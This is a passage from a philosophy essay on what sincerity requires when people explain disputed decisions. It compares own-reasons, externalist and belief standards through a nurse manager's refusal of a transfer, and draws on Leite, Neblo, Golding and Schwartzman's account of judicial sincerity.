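This objection seems right as far as it goes, and it changes how we should describe many cases like Ruth's. Her dislike of Daniel may have made her check the rulebook more carefully than she would have for someone else. But if she then refused because the rule forbade the transfer, the rule is her own reason, and her dislike only explains why she looked for it. She is not mistaken about her reason, so the case belongs with version 1. For version 4 to apply, she must have acted on something else, such as a wish to get back at Daniel. Freitag's change-of-mind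 test helps to tell the two cases apart. If she would still have refused on learning that the ward was fully staffed, her decision probably did not rest on the rule.

The objection is less helpful with the swapped photographs. A participant who chose a blonde woman cannot have chosen her for her dark hair, so if he gives that reason, he is wrong about his reasons as well as their causes. But he may be answering a different question. He is holding a photograph that he believes he chose, and may think the experimenter is asking what is attractive about the woman in it. "Her dark hair" could be a good answer to that. He would then be wrong about which face he chose, but would not have invented a memory of how he chose it. Johansson and colleagues checked whether people spoke in the present or the past tense, which might have shown which question they were answering, but found no difference between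 swapped and ordinary trials.

The experiments therefore support a narrower conclusion than some critics of the own-reasons standard want. People often do not know what influenced them, and they are sometimes wrong about their reasons too. A defender of the standard can accept both points, because requiring sincerity does not guarantee accuracy. Similarly, we want witnesses to be honest even though honest witnesses sometimes identify the wrong suspect.

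### Lying, confabulating and rationalizing

Ruth could be lying, confabulating or rationalizing when she says "I refused because the rule forbids it," and what she must do to be sincere can differ in each case.

If she knows that she refused out of dislike, she is lying, at least if her words make a claim about her own reason, as "because" suggests. She only has to stop lying, even if that means declining to say why she refused.

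A confabulator believes her own account, so it is no use telling Ruth to avoid a mistake she cannot detect. But she does have some control over how confidently she speaks and how she responds to evidence. She can say, "As far as I can tell, it was the rule." If a colleague points out that she has released other nurses when the ward was short-staffed, she ought to reconsider her explanation. If she repeats it without doing so, her good faith becomes doubtful. Eriksson's requirement that speakers have proper grounds for presenting themselves as they do would support this demand, which is much weaker than requiring her to be right.

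Rationalizing means finding a justification for something one did on other grounds. It overlaps with lying and confabulating. A rationalizer who knowingly presents the justification as her original reason is lying. If she has convinced herself that it was her reason, she is confabulating, usually with a motive. The people in the stocking experiment may have confabulated without rationalizing, since they had very little to defend. Nisbett and Wilson designed most of their studies so that participants' self-esteem would not be at stake.

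Sincerity can require a rationalizer to be accurate about when she found her justification. If Ruth refuses Daniel the transfer out of anger and finds that evening that the rule forbids it, she can tell him the next day that she learned this after refusing. He learns about the rule, and she makes no false claim about why she refused. This becomes harder with time, because a justification she has repeated often enough may come to feel like her original reason.

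It is fair to blame the liar but not the confabulator, even though Daniel ends up with the same false belief either way, because the standard is meant to guide speakers and only the liar knows that the explanation is false. Many people misremember dates, and nobody thinks that this permits someone to give a wrong date on purpose. The experiments excuse Ruth only if she honestly credits the rule.

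### Making a reason one's own

A more ambitious reply denies that an explainer always has her reasons before she states them. Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, argues that people can settle what their reasons for holding a belief are by sincerely stating them. He points out that when somebody asks us why we believe something, we usually consider the evidence and not our own psychological history. If a person replied that, to the best of his knowledge, his reasons were such and such, we would often tell him to make up his mind.

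On this view, stating a reason is something like declaring an intention. The speaker commits herself to the reason, and if it turns out to be a bad one, she has to give up the belief or find a better reason. Leite argues that the opposing view, that she merely reports a fact about her psychology, would let her escape criticism too easily. If someone refuted her stated reason, she could reply that her belief might really be based on something else, and keep the belief.

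He also thinks that many beliefs are not based on any particular reason until the question arises. His own belief that he lives in the United States fits with countless other things he believes, but it would be hard to say which of them it is based on. Some decisions may be like this too. Ruth might have refused Daniel at the end of a long shift, with several things in mind but without settling on any of them as her reason. When he asks her why, she thinks it over, decides that the rule settles the matter, and resolves to release him once the ward has enough staff. If we extend Leite's account to decisions, the rule can become her reason for *maintaining* the refusal, but not her reason for having refused the night before.

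Leite himself sets limits that exclude the harder cases. For a belief to rest on a reason, he requires two things:

- The person believes the reason, endorses it as adequate, and is committed to responding appropriately if it proves inadequate.
- These endorsements and commitments play an appropriate role in explaining her belief, thinking and conduct.

A rationalizer can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Leite says explicitly that someone may sincerely offer reasons, and even use them in private thought, without making them his own. They are not his own because they do not explain why he believes as he does. The same is true of Ruth in version 4 if dislike is still why she refuses. However often she cites the rule, she will still refuse when the new nurses arrive.

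A speaker who *knows* that the rule did not move her is in an even worse position. Leite says that being able to produce a good argument does not make someone justified unless she is also sincere and does not already hold the belief for bad reasons. Ruth could still put her resentment aside and keep her refusal in place only for as long as the rule requires it. She could then sincerely say, "I'm sticking to this because of the rule." By then the rule would be her own reason, so she would meet the own-reasons standard. Leite's argument shows that people can acquire reasons late, but not that they may cite reasons they never acquired.

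### Being held to a stated reason

The philosopher Jesse Summers defends rationalizing partly because it can hold people to the reasons they state. After telling Daniel that the staffing rule forbids his transfer, Ruth may find it harder to let a friend transfer when the ward is just as short of nurses. She may notice the inconsistency herself, or Daniel can point it out. So a reason that had nothing to do with her first decision could make her next one fairer.

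There is some support for the idea that rationalizing affects later choices. In Vogel and colleagues' experiment, participants who mistakenly rejected an outcome they had wanted also changed their later preferences. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, offer a formal model in which people adjust their preferences to make past choices look right, and then act partly on the adjusted preferences. A person in the model maximizes

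(1 − γ) × material utility + γ × rationalization utility,

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much she cares about justifying herself. Material utility reflects her actual preferences. Rationalization utility measures how close her whole course of action comes to the best one available, judged by the preferences she has adopted, so it is zero at most.

Their main example is Bob, who has paid $100 for a ticket to a basketball game and wakes up to a snowstorm. The game is worth 180 to him, and the drive through the snow costs him 200. If he stays at home, he has lost 100. If he goes, his material utility is 180 − 200 − 100 = −120, which is worse. But if he persuades himself that the game is worth at least 300, he can make both the purchase and the trip look sensible. His rationalization utility is then zero, and his total utility is (1 − γ) × −120. When γ is greater than one sixth,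 this is better than −100, so he goes. If the ticket had been free, he would have had no mistake to justify and would have stayed at home.

The model supports Summers only indirectly, because it is about preferences people adopt to avoid regret, not reasons they give to others. It also suggests that the benefit has a drawback, since rationalizing can bind people to their mistakes. If Ruth has persuaded herself that minimum staffing matters above everything else, she may refuse a nurse a sensible transfer for which she could have sought an exception. Whether being bound is good for anyone depends on how good the reason is.

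Summers's argument works best for people who believe their rationalizations. They have a motive to be consistent, since departing from the stated reason would count against their view of themselves. A speaker who knows the reason was a pretext has less motive to be consistent, and can drop the reason when it becomes inconvenient if nobody is watching. Other people can still hold her to it: Daniel can remind Ruth what she told him, whether or not she meant it, and she may apply the rule to her friend just to avoid embarrassment. But people can be held to a lie in the same way, so this benefit does not show that her explanation was sincere.

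## The argument that an externalist standard empties sincerity

The externalist standard avoids these problems of self-knowledge because neither Ruth nor Daniel has to know what moved her. Her explanation meets the standard if the staffing rule forbids Daniel's transfer, and they can check that by reading the rule and counting the nurses on the ward.

Critics think an externalist standard leaves sincerity with no role, and they have two different objections. The conceptual objection is that sincerity is about how people's words relate to their minds, so a standard that ignores their minds must be measuring something else. The practical objection is that people can find an acceptable reason for almost any decision that someone might dispute, so almost anyone can meet a standard that requires only one.

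### The conceptual form

The conceptual argument runs as follows.

1. Whether someone explains a decision sincerely depends on how her words relate to her own mind.
2. Whether her explanation passes the externalist standard depends only on whether the cited reason in fact supports the decision.
3. People can cite a good reason while misrepresenting their own minds, and can cite a bad one without misrepresenting them.
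4. Therefore, passing the externalist standard is not the same as being sincere.

Searle, Ridge, Moran and Eriksson would all accept premise 1. Despite their differences, none of them would use the hospital's rules to decide whether Ruth was sincere. Premise 2 just restates the externalist standard.

Ruth's case supports premise 3. She passes the externalist standard when she cites a rule that she wrongly thinks does not apply, and fails it when she honestly cites one that the hospital has repealed. If "sincere" meant "passes the externalist standard", Ruth would be sincere when she is bluffing and insincere when she is merely out of date.

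So "sincere" would still exclude some people under an externalist standard, but it would exclude the wrong ones, such as the honest manager with the old rulebook.

Schwartzman makes a similar point about judges by comparing two principles of legitimacy. The first requires a judge to *have* a sufficient reason for his decision and to make that reason public. The second requires him to *believe* that the reason he makes public is sufficient. A judge can satisfy either principle while violating the other, because he can have a sufficient reason without believing it is sufficient, or believe a reason is sufficient when it is not.

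We also ask about sincerity after agreeing that an act was right. *Corporate Sincerity*, a paper on how we judge companies, discusses accusations of reputation washing, in which critics doubt that a company deserves moral credit for something justified it has done. On the paper's account, a company is sincere when people are meant to understand its statement or action as expressing certain values, and those values actually guide it. If sincerity only required that good reasons be available, the critics would have nothing left to question once they agreed that the action was justified.

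The externalist's comparison with a mathematical proof does not show that the speaker is sincere. A student who copies out a valid proof of a theorem she disbelieves has given a correct proof, but nobody would praise her sincerity for it. The comparison suggests instead that some explanations do not need to be sincere, which is a better claim for the externalist to make.

### Golding's reply

The legal philosopher Martin Golding makes that claim about judges in *Legal Reasoning* (1984). He thinks it would be unfortunate if a judge did not sincerely hold the reasons in his opinion, but that in an important respect this would be "irrelevant to the justifiability of the decision", which depends on how well the judge has reasoned it.

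The conceptual argument has no force against this. Golding can say that Ruth was insincere when she cited a rule she thought did not apply, and that her refusal was still justified. He uses "sincere" in its ordinary sense and denies only that a decision needs a sincere explanation to be justified. So the conceptual argument succeeds against anyone who offers the externalist standard as an account of what sincerity is, but it gives no reason to reject the standard as a test of explanations.

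Many others agree with Golding. Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, reports that most recent writers on the subject argue for or take for granted a sharp line between "discovery", how a judge actually reaches a decision, and "justification", how she defends it in public. Neil MacCormick held that what prompts a judge to favour one side is quite separate from whether there are good reasons to favour it. On Silveira's reading, Joseph Raz went further and thought it enough that people do what a reason requires, even if they do it by chance. Wellman (1985), in *Practical Reasoning and Judicial Justification*, likewise says that what concerns us about a court's justification is whether its arguments are valid, not the psychological stages that led the judge to a conclusion.

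In Silveira's example of the difference, John's wife invites him to a party, and he decides to stay at home because he feels lazy. He tells her that they are short of money and should save the cost of a babysitter. This may well be true, and it may be a good reason to stay in. On Golding's view, John's wife can assess the decision by looking at their bank balance.

But John's wife may have wanted to know why he wasn't coming. Golding's claim is about justifying a decision, and his book distinguishes justifying reasons from explanatory ones. Even if sincerity is irrelevant to whether staying at home was sensible, it could still matter to whether John has honestly explained why he stayed. An externalist who relies on Golding must therefore also assume that people who ask for an explanation want, or are entitled to, only a justification. That is far from obvious when a wife asks her husband.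 It is more plausible when the losing party asks a court, although Schwartzman answers Golding even there, arguing that judges who believe the reasons they give are more likely to give sufficient ones.

Silveira makes a different argument against Golding's side, that how someone reached a decision can affect how well justified it is. He borrows a case from Bruce Anderson, who has studied how judges and arbitrators reach decisions. A woman was opening the boot of her car when a moving car hit the car parked next to hers, pushing it into her. Which of two insurance companies had to pay depended on whether she was an "occupant" of her car. The arbitrator compared the wording of the relevant legislation and an agreement on claims, looked in a dictionary, read earlier cases and checked how other Canadian provinces defined the word before concluding that she was not. Silveira thinks this work made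 the decision better justified, even if the arbitrator would have reached the same result without it.

This argument has some merit. Silveira gives the example of someone who believes it is raining because of a coin toss. The belief may be true, but the person is not justified in holding it. Similarly, we would think less of an arbitrator who had tossed a coin and then looked up the law. However, Golding could accept that the *arbitrator* would have acted badly and still say that the *decision* was justified, provided the law supported it. He can also see value in looking up the law, because it turns up reasons and objections that the arbitrator can then put in writing.

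The example is about care, not sincerity. Ruth could spend an evening researching the staffing rule out of spite, consult every earlier transfer, and thoroughly explain a refusal that still did not rest on the rule. If better research improves the justification, it does so whatever her motive was.

### The practical form

Golding's reply does not address the practical form of the argument, which is about whether the externalist standard is useful. That question remains even if a decision can be justified without a sincere explanation.

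1. Almost every disputed decision has some acceptable reason in its favour, and the people who made it can usually find one.
2. The externalist standard allows explainers to cite any acceptable reason, whatever moved them.
3. So almost anyone can give an acceptable explanation of a disputed decision without changing the decision.
4. If almost anyone can meet a requirement without changing their decision, the requirement hardly restrains them, and listeners learn little when they meet it.
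5. Therefore, the externalist standard hardly restrains explainers and tells their listeners little.

The arbitration illustrates premise 1. Silveira points out that the opposite decision would also have been easy to defend under the legislation. The woman was reaching into the open boot of her own car, so the arbitrator could have called her an occupant without stretching the word much. An arbitrator who owed one of the companies a favour could therefore easily have found a respectable reason to decide for it.

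The political scientist Michael Neblo develops this worry in *Motive Matters* (2014). He criticizes the philosopher John Rawls, the best-known defender of public reason, which is the view that political power must be justified by reasons that those subject to it can accept. Rawls holds that citizens arguing about basic political questions should not rest their case on a "comprehensive doctrine" such as Catholicism. For example, a Catholic who opposes abortion should not cite the Pope's authority, but she may cite the value of human life, because she can expect other reasonable people to give that some weight.

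Neblo asks what happens when someone's public reasons are acceptable but his actual reasons are not. He imagines a person who opposes affirmative action because he dislikes black people, and who would otherwise oppose it less strongly or not at all. Reasonable people can oppose affirmative action, so he uses their respectable arguments in public and says nothing objectionable there.

Rawls could try to exclude him by requiring sincerity, and Neblo distinguishes a weak requirement from a strong one. Under the weak sincerity constraint, speakers must sincerely believe that

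- the reasons they offer do not depend on any comprehensive doctrine,
- other people would reasonably recognise this, and
- someone could reasonably think that the reasons carry significant weight.

Citizens do not have to find the reasons they offer decisive themselves, but under Neblo's strong constraint they must believe that those reasons are the strongest coherent set of public reasons they know of. In Neblo's counterfactual version of this constraint, a citizen who would reach a different view if she set her comprehensive doctrine aside must support that view, even if she thinks a reasonable person could defend the one she prefers.

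Neblo thinks Rawls mostly stops short of the strong constraint, and that the weak one invites free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to bear the burden. Everyone benefits from living in a society that tolerates reasonable disagreement, but this works only if people actually limit themselves to public reasons when they decide what to support. Each person does even better if everyone else observes the limit while she decides as she likes and finds a public reason afterwards. He compares people who do this to tax cheats and draft dodgers.

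Neblo sees two differences between tax cheating and insincere public reasoning, and he thinks both make the problem worse. Tax cheats have to worry about audits, but nobody can audit public reasons without asking whether speakers mean them. People also know when they are cheating, or at least could know, whereas those who rationalize may half believe themselves. Neblo thinks that public reason could fail to constrain decisions even when everybody acts in good conscience. The weak constraint requires only that a speaker believe a reasonable person might find her argument weighty, and she can believe that honestly.

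He sums up the problem by saying that public reason may reduce the number of "why's" without affecting the "what's". Some arguments disappear from public debate, but everyone can still support the same policies as before.

### How well the free-riding argument fits the externalist standard

Neblo's argument does not apply directly to the externalist standard, because even his weak constraint requires speakers to have certain beliefs. Suppose Ruth thinks the staffing rule does not apply to Daniel. If she also thinks nobody could reasonably read it as applying to him, she violates the weak constraint by citing the rule. If she thinks the wording is arguable and her reading is merely the better one, she satisfies the constraint. She meets the externalist standard in both cases, because the rule does apply to Daniel.

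The weak constraint can also be the more lenient of the two. If Ruth cites a rule without knowing that the hospital has repealed it, she has all the beliefs the weak constraint requires, but she fails the externalist standard because her reason is bad. So an externalist can say that free riders satisfy Neblo's constraint easily because it requires only that a reason seem reasonable, and that they would find it harder to satisfy if it required the reason to be good.

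How much harder the externalist standard is to meet depends on whether anyone can tell good reasons from merely plausible ones. When people disagree about affirmative action, no one can settle which of the plausible arguments are good. Listeners therefore accept plausible reasons, and the externalist standard works much like the weak constraint without the requirement of belief. On Ruth's ward, though, a colleague in the personnel office could tell Daniel in five minutes whether the rule was still in force.

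Neblo does not defend the own-reasons standard either. He exempts cases in which a majority is sincerely committed to acceptable arguments but also has unacceptable motives that favor the same decision. He even sees some respect in their leaving those motives out. He objects to decisions that would have gone the other way if people had relied only on arguments they were sincerely committed to. In Ruth's case, then, it matters whether she would have refused a nurse she liked. If she would have, Neblo has little to object to, even though dislike moved her this time. If she would have bent the rule for a friend, her refusal is the kind of decision he objects to.

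Neblo's evidence is uneven. His text is a June 2014 draft that Ohio State University still lists as a working paper, and some of its references are only notes about what to cite. He admits that it is an empirical question whether nearly every national issue has some plausible basis for reasonable disagreement, but says the claim has ample support. The main research he mentions is by Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro, who found that politicians tend to choose their policies first and then use polls to pick the most effective rationale from a large pool. This finding supports the idea that politicians have more reasons available than they need, but it does not show that those reasons are good.

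The draft's most striking example concerns voting in Alabama. In 1901, delegates to a state convention took the vote away from people convicted of certain crimes, and said openly that they wanted to establish white supremacy as far as the federal constitution allowed. The US Supreme Court struck the provision down in 1985. By Neblo's account, Alabama's legislature soon debated similar measures, and this time its members gave only publicly acceptable reasons. More people lost the vote than before, though he attributes this partly to harsher drug laws. He concedes that racial animosity may have played no part the second time, but finds that very hard to believe.

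If he is right about the legislators' motives, the case shows that the stated reasons can change with little effect on the result. But an externalist could use the same case to argue that requiring sincerity is hopeless. Once the court had treated the delegates' stated motives as a ground for striking down the provision, legislators who shared those motives had a strong incentive to keep quiet about them.

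### Some invented figures

A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on the number of free riders. Of 100 refusals like Ruth's, the staffing rule moved the manager in 60, and something else did in the other 40. All 60 managers who acted on the rule cite it.

If the other 40 managers cite the rule too, Daniel learns nothing about his own manager's motive from hearing her cite it. The chance that the rule moved her stays at 60 per cent. But if only four of the 40 cite the rule, and the rest say nothing or admit their real reason, then 64 managers cite it and it moved 60 of them, so the chance rises to about 94 per cent.

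In general, if *b* is the share of managers who acted on the rule, and *f* is the share of the others who cite it anyway, the chance that the rule moved a manager who cites it is

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

When *f* is 1, this equals *b*, and citing the rule conveys nothing. Game theorists call this pooling, meaning that people with different motives all send the same signal. Neblo says voters are in this position with politicians, since honest and cynical attacks on opponents look alike.

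An externalist has two answers to this calculation. One is that requiring sincerity does not by itself bring *f* down to 10 per cent, because a manager willing to deceive Daniel will cite the rule whether or not we call that insincere. Neblo cites research by Kathleen McGraw, who concluded that people are bad at detecting deception, and that politicians are hard to catch partly because voters meet them through the media and miss non-verbal cues. He is still hopeful, because most people pay their taxes as long as they expect most others to do the same, even though audits are rare and the penalties are small compared with what they could gain by cheating. A norm of sincerity might work the same way, but some people would have to enforce it, and Neblo looks to journalists, parties and voters to do so.

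The externalist's other answer is that the calculation measures what Daniel learns about his manager's motive, when Daniel should be asking whether the refusal was justified. *A more liberal public reason liberalism* likewise argues that requiring citizens to offer adequate secular motivating reasons for coercive laws is untenable, and that we should concentrate on whether the reasons offered for and against those laws justify them.

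But a version of the problem arises for justification too. Suppose that 70 of the 100 refusals are justified, and that managers can always cite a passable reason for a justified refusal. If they can also find one for six of the 30 unjustified refusals, Daniel will hear a passable reason in 76 cases, 70 of them justified, so hearing one raises the chance that a refusal is justified from 70 to 92 per cent. If they can find one for 27 of the 30, he will hear a passable reason in 97 cases, and the chance rises only to 72 per cent.

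This is the more damaging result for an externalist, because it does not depend on Daniel caring about anyone's motives. Even if he only wants to know whether the refusal was justified, he learns almost nothing from a passable reason when managers can find one for nearly every unjustified refusal.

### What the externalist standard still excludes

The obvious reply is that passable reasons are not so easy to find, since the externalist standard excludes the many bad ones. Wellman insists that a theory of judicial justification would be useless if it approved every argument a judge might make, however specious. He considers the objection that judges reach contrary results on indistinguishable facts, and that lawyers cannot agree on which opinions are well reasoned. He answers that judges and lawyers argue about these matters, and would have no reason to do so unless they assumed shared standards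 for telling good legal arguments from bad ones.

One of Neblo's own examples helps the externalist. He says that some Democratic members of Congress opposed fuel-efficiency standards under pressure from industry and unions, and covered this by arguing that lighter cars would be less safe. He then shows that this argument is bad. People in a heavy car may be more likely to survive a given collision, but the car's weight and stopping distance make it more likely to be in one, and more likely to kill the people in the other car. This criticism would have been just as strong if he had said nothing about the politicians' motives.

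Having to find a good reason can also change what people decide. Silveira suggests that John may have chosen to stay at home only because he knew he could mention the cost of a babysitter. If they had had plenty of money and a grandmother next door, he might have gone out. Similarly, some managers will grant a transfer because they cannot think of a respectable reason to refuse it. The invented figures count only refusals, so they leave these managers out. Neblo thinks public reason has at most a marginal effect of this kind on politics because politicians have so many rationales to choose from, but a manager who has to point to a written rule has far fewer.

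Whether these replies succeed depends on what it takes for a reason to "support" a decision. A reason can count in favour of a decision without being enough to justify it. For example, a manager on a fully staffed ward might refuse a nurse's transfer out of dislike and cite continuity of care. Patients do benefit from seeing familiar nurses, so this is a genuine reason against the transfer, but it is also a reason against every other transfer, including those the hospital ought to allow. If the externalist standard requires only that a reason count in favour of the decision, the manager's explanation meets it, and the practical argument is correct, because almost everyone who makes a disputed decision will have such a reason.

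An externalist can avoid this by requiring a *sufficient* reason, one that shows the decision was correct. An unjustified refusal has no sufficient reason, so in the calculation the share of unjustified refusals with a passable reason would fall to zero, and an explanation that passed would guarantee that the refusal was justified. This is the externalist's best defence, but it makes the standard as hard to apply as the original question is to answer. To know whether the explanation passes, Daniel has to work out whether the refusal was justified, and he can hardly rely on the explanation for that. For some decisions there may be no single right answer. Wellman, who defends shared standards of legal argument, rejects Ronald Dworkin's claim that every legal dispute must have one.

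So the practical form survives, though it applies to fewer decisions than its defenders suggest. It is strong when decision-makers have wide discretion, when reasonable people disagree about how much each reason weighs, or when listeners cannot check what they hear. Many political decisions are like this, as are many decisions about hiring, promotion and transfers. It is weak when the reason is specific and easy to check. Daniel can learn a good deal from being told that the staffing rule forbids his transfer, because a manager with a fully staffed ward could not have said so without being caught. He would learn very little from hearing about continuity of care, and since that is a good reason, asking whether it is one would not help him.

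## Citing a reason one believes sufficient but did not act on

Unlike the externalist standard, the belief standard forbids Ruth to bluff by citing a rule she thinks does not apply. It still does not require her to know what moved her. The standard's fullest defence is Schwartzman's essay on judges.

### The ground the judge leaves out

Schwartzman describes a judge on a panel of three who thought two grounds, one broad and one narrow, were each sufficient to decide the case. He preferred the broad ground because it would extend the law in a direction he liked, but he left it out and based the unanimous opinion on the narrow one, either to save time or to keep the peace with colleagues who thought the broad ground was bad law.

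Schwartzman thinks nobody can complain about this, because the judge owed the parties a reason he believed sufficient and gave them one. The judge could also have written a separate opinion defending the broad ground, which might have helped later courts decide how the law should develop. Schwartzman thinks such openness is often valuable but goes beyond a judge's duty.

The example does not specify which grounds moved the judge. If both did, he has published one of his own reasons. But he may have made up his mind on the broad ground and considered the narrow one only when his colleagues raised it. He would then meet the belief standard but not the own-reasons standard, at least if the opinion counts as his explanation as well as the court's.

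In a talk about the essay, Schwartzman describes an episode from a biography of Justice Lewis Powell. Powell had circulated an opinion in *Bakke*, the US Supreme Court's first ruling on affirmative action in higher education, and Justice Harry Blackmun was taking months to decide whether to join it. Meanwhile, Blackmun wrote an opinion in a tax case. Powell agreed with the result but said privately that he would have had a junior lawyer fired for writing it. He joined the opinion anyway, telling a clerk, "we don't want to upset Harry in Bakke."

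Perhaps Powell only disliked the way Blackmun had written the opinion. If he thought the reasoning was wrong, by Schwartzman's principle he should not have joined the opinion. If he thought the reasoning was sufficient but would have preferred another ground, he was sincere without being fully candid.

Whichever of these is right, Powell signed for the sake of *Bakke*. That alone does not violate even the own-reasons standard, because the opinion explains why one side won the tax case, not why Powell signed. Whether he meets that standard depends on what persuaded him that this side should win. If it was a ground that Blackmun's opinion left out, he fails the standard, though he can still meet the belief standard.

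### Having a reason, giving it and believing it

Schwartzman starts by claiming that judges must *have* sufficient reasons for their decisions, whether or not they state them. A trial judge who upholds an objection without explanation meets this requirement if she could defend her ruling. His main argument is that courts have the power of the state behind them and many litigants did not choose to be in court, so a judge who imposes a decision on them without a good reason oppresses them and fails to treat them as people who can understand and respond to reasons.

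Schwartzman then argues that judges must make their reasons public. Litigants cannot assess a reason they have not heard, and others can correct a judge's mistakes only if they can see them. Litigants also seem to want reasons. He cites Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who reported that her appeals court at the time offered parties an immediate decision if they would do without a written opinion, and that nobody had accepted in her nearly five years there.

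The principle of public legal justification holds that a decision is legitimate only if the judge has a sufficient reason for it and publishes that reason. The principle of judicial sincerity requires her to believe that the reason she publishes is sufficient. Schwartzman amends the sincerity principle so that a judge may publicly assert *only* reasons she believes are sufficient, because otherwise she could hide one such reason among many she does not believe. She may still discuss arguments she rejects, as long as she does not present them as her own.

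| What the judge does | Public legal justification | Judicial sincerity | Amended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a sufficient ground that she thinks is insufficient | meets | fails | fails |
| Cites an insufficient ground that she thinks is sufficient | fails | meets | meets |
| Cites a sufficient ground that she believes in, and another that she thinks is wrong | meets | meets | fails |
| Decides out of dislike for a litigant, and cites a sufficient ground that she believes in | meets | meets | meets |

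The last row is a courtroom version of Ruth's case, and it shows that none of these principles is about motive. But they are only some of the necessary conditions of legitimacy, so Schwartzman could still say that the judge who disliked the litigant should have withdrawn because she was biased. That would be a complaint about her judging and leave open whether her explanation was sincere.

Taken literally, the amended version is too strict about reasons that work together. A judge may think three considerations jointly justify her decision, although none would be enough alone. She would have to present them as a single reason. Similarly, if Ruth adds that Daniel would be hard to replace, and thinks this is true but not enough to justify refusing him, she should say it is only a supporting point.

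### Two answers to Golding

Golding thought a judge's sincerity irrelevant to whether her decision is justified, so he could accept public legal justification without requiring the judge to believe it. Schwartzman gives two arguments for requiring belief as well.

Judges are more likely to give sufficient reasons if they believe those reasons are sufficient. Suppose a judge considers 100 possible grounds for a decision, of which 50 are sufficient, and assesses 80 per cent of each kind correctly. She will judge 50 to be sufficient, and 40 of them will be. Of the 50 she rejects, only 10 will be sufficient. If she publishes a ground she believes sufficient, it has an 80 per cent chance of being so, compared with 20 per cent for one she rejects.

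On this calculation, sincerity is useful as a means to good reasons, which Golding could accept without changing his view. But Schwartzman points out that a judge has to rely on her own beliefs to decide which reasons are sufficient. If we tell her to give a sufficient reason, she can only give one she believes is sufficient. A judge who knowingly gives a reason she does not believe is sufficient is not trying to justify her decision, even if she happens to do so.

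The obvious exception is a judge who relies on others' judgment. If Powell thought Blackmun understood tax law better than he did, he might reasonably have trusted Blackmun's reasoning over his own doubts. But then he would presumably have come to believe that Blackmun's reasoning was sufficient, even if he could not have defended it himself.

The argument works less well for people who acquire their beliefs while looking for a justification. Suppose a judge badly wants a certain result and so accepts all 50 of the sufficient grounds and 40 of the insufficient ones. Only 50 of the 90 grounds she believes in are sufficient, so any one of them has a 56 per cent chance of being sufficient. She is as sincere as the careful judge, but her sincerity is worth much less. Similarly, Ruth's belief that the rule covers Daniel is good evidence if she held it before he applied for the transfer, but weaker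 evidence if she went through the rulebook that evening hoping to find a reason to refuse him.

Schwartzman also argues that insincere reasons protect the real ones from criticism. When judges publish reasons they do not believe, he says, public discussion of "the actual grounds for legal judgments" becomes harder or even impossible. Fewer mistakes come to light, and the quality of decisions suffers.

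### Which grounds are "actual"

This argument faces a difficulty because a judge can believe a reason is sufficient without basing her decision on it. If she rules against a litigant out of dislike and cites a statute that she considers sufficient, she satisfies Schwartzman's principle. Her critics can discuss the statute but not the dislike. If insincerity is harmful because it hides the actual ground of a decision, her explanation is harmful too, and the argument supports the own-reasons standard.

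Other parts of the essay support the same conclusion. Schwartzman says that when judges give no reasons, outsiders can guess at them, but the guesses are a poor substitute because they may have nothing to do with the actual grounds. A justification that the judge thought of afterwards has the same defect. He also says that public discussion can correct obvious displays of prejudice. It can do so only if the prejudice is visible. And he argues that litigants who present reasons to a court can expect it to decide by assessing those reasons. A judge who was going to rule against them whatever they said disappoints that expectation, even if she later finds a ground she believes in.

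Schwartzman could reply that he uses "actual grounds" to mean the legal grounds of a judgment. Later courts follow a court's published opinion, not the private thoughts of the judge who wrote it. This is a natural way to talk about a court, and it fits the panel of three, whose judgment did rest on the narrow ground.

But in that sense of "actual grounds", the argument no longer shows that judges need to believe what they publish, because later courts can follow an insincere opinion and scholars can test its reasoning. So the argument seems to require more than belief if we care about what moved the judge, and not even belief if we care only about the published ground.

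Requiring a judge to believe the reasons she cites, but not to have acted on them, has some merit as a middle position because it affects how she responds to criticism. Suppose a scholar shows that the statute does not support the ruling. A judge who believed the argument, even though it did not move her, now has to give it up, while a judge who never believed it can go on citing it. If the first judge wants to decide the next case the same way, she must find another reason she believes, and she may fail. Criticism can therefore restrain her without revealing why she wanted the result. How much it restrains her depends on how easily she can convince herself of a new argument.

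Schwartzman might also say that judges should be praised for revealing what moved them but need not do so, as with writing a separate opinion. That would be consistent with the rest of his view. But he could then no longer answer Golding by relying on access to the judge's actual motives, and would be left mainly with the claim that judges who believe their reasons tend to give better ones.

### Too much sincerity or too little

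Critics of judicial candour would say that even the amended principle asks too much. Suppose a judge's two colleagues write an opinion with two grounds, and he accepts one but thinks the other is wrong. The original principle would let him sign, since the opinion contains a reason he believes is sufficient. The amended one would require him either to persuade his colleagues to remove the other ground or to write separately. Critics fear that this would produce fragmented opinions, weaker precedents and resentful colleagues, and that the public would respect a divided court less. In his talk, Schwartzman quotes Judge Richard Posner, who treats the dishonesty of signing an opinion one thinks wrong as one more drawback to weigh against the benefits. Posner thought that three justices in *Bush v. Gore*, the case that ended the recount in the 2000 presidential election, might have signed such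 an opinion so that the court could give a majority rationale.

Schwartzman's main reply is that judges owe people reasons for using force against them, and should not neglect this duty to get along better with colleagues. He also doubts the predictions. In some countries, each judge on a panel traditionally gives a separate opinion, and the law there is stable. Separate opinions also tell lawyers more about what each judge thinks. As for public respect, the Supreme Court was unanimous in *Brown v. Board of Education* and *Cooper v. Aaron*, its best-known rulings on school segregation, and white southerners still resisted on a massive scale. The Court was bitterly divided in *Bush v. Gore*, but research published in 2007 concluded that public confidence in it had survived.

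These examples show that unanimity is not always enough to secure compliance and that a court can survive without it. They don't show that it never helps, since resistance to *Brown* might have been even worse if the court had split, and Schwartzman admits that the effect is hard to know. The moral reply is stronger, but it needs explaining here because the parties have received one reason that all three judges believe. Part of the explanation is that precedents affect other people. If the judge signs, later litigants may think the whole panel accepted the ground he thinks is wrong.

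Schwartzman allows exceptions when the law itself is gravely immoral. A judge may then have to choose between applying it, rejecting it openly, resigning, and lying about what it requires. He thinks cases that justify lying should be rare in most constitutional democracies, and that the judge sacrifices something of value even when the lie is justified.

The opposite objection is that judges should give the best reasons they have, not merely sufficient ones. Schwartzman has some sympathy for it, partly because criticism is most useful when it addresses the strongest arguments. But the requirement would rule out the compromise on the panel of three, where the judges disagreed about which ground was best but agreed that one was good enough. He sees no harm in judges also considering collegiality once they have given the parties an adequate reason.

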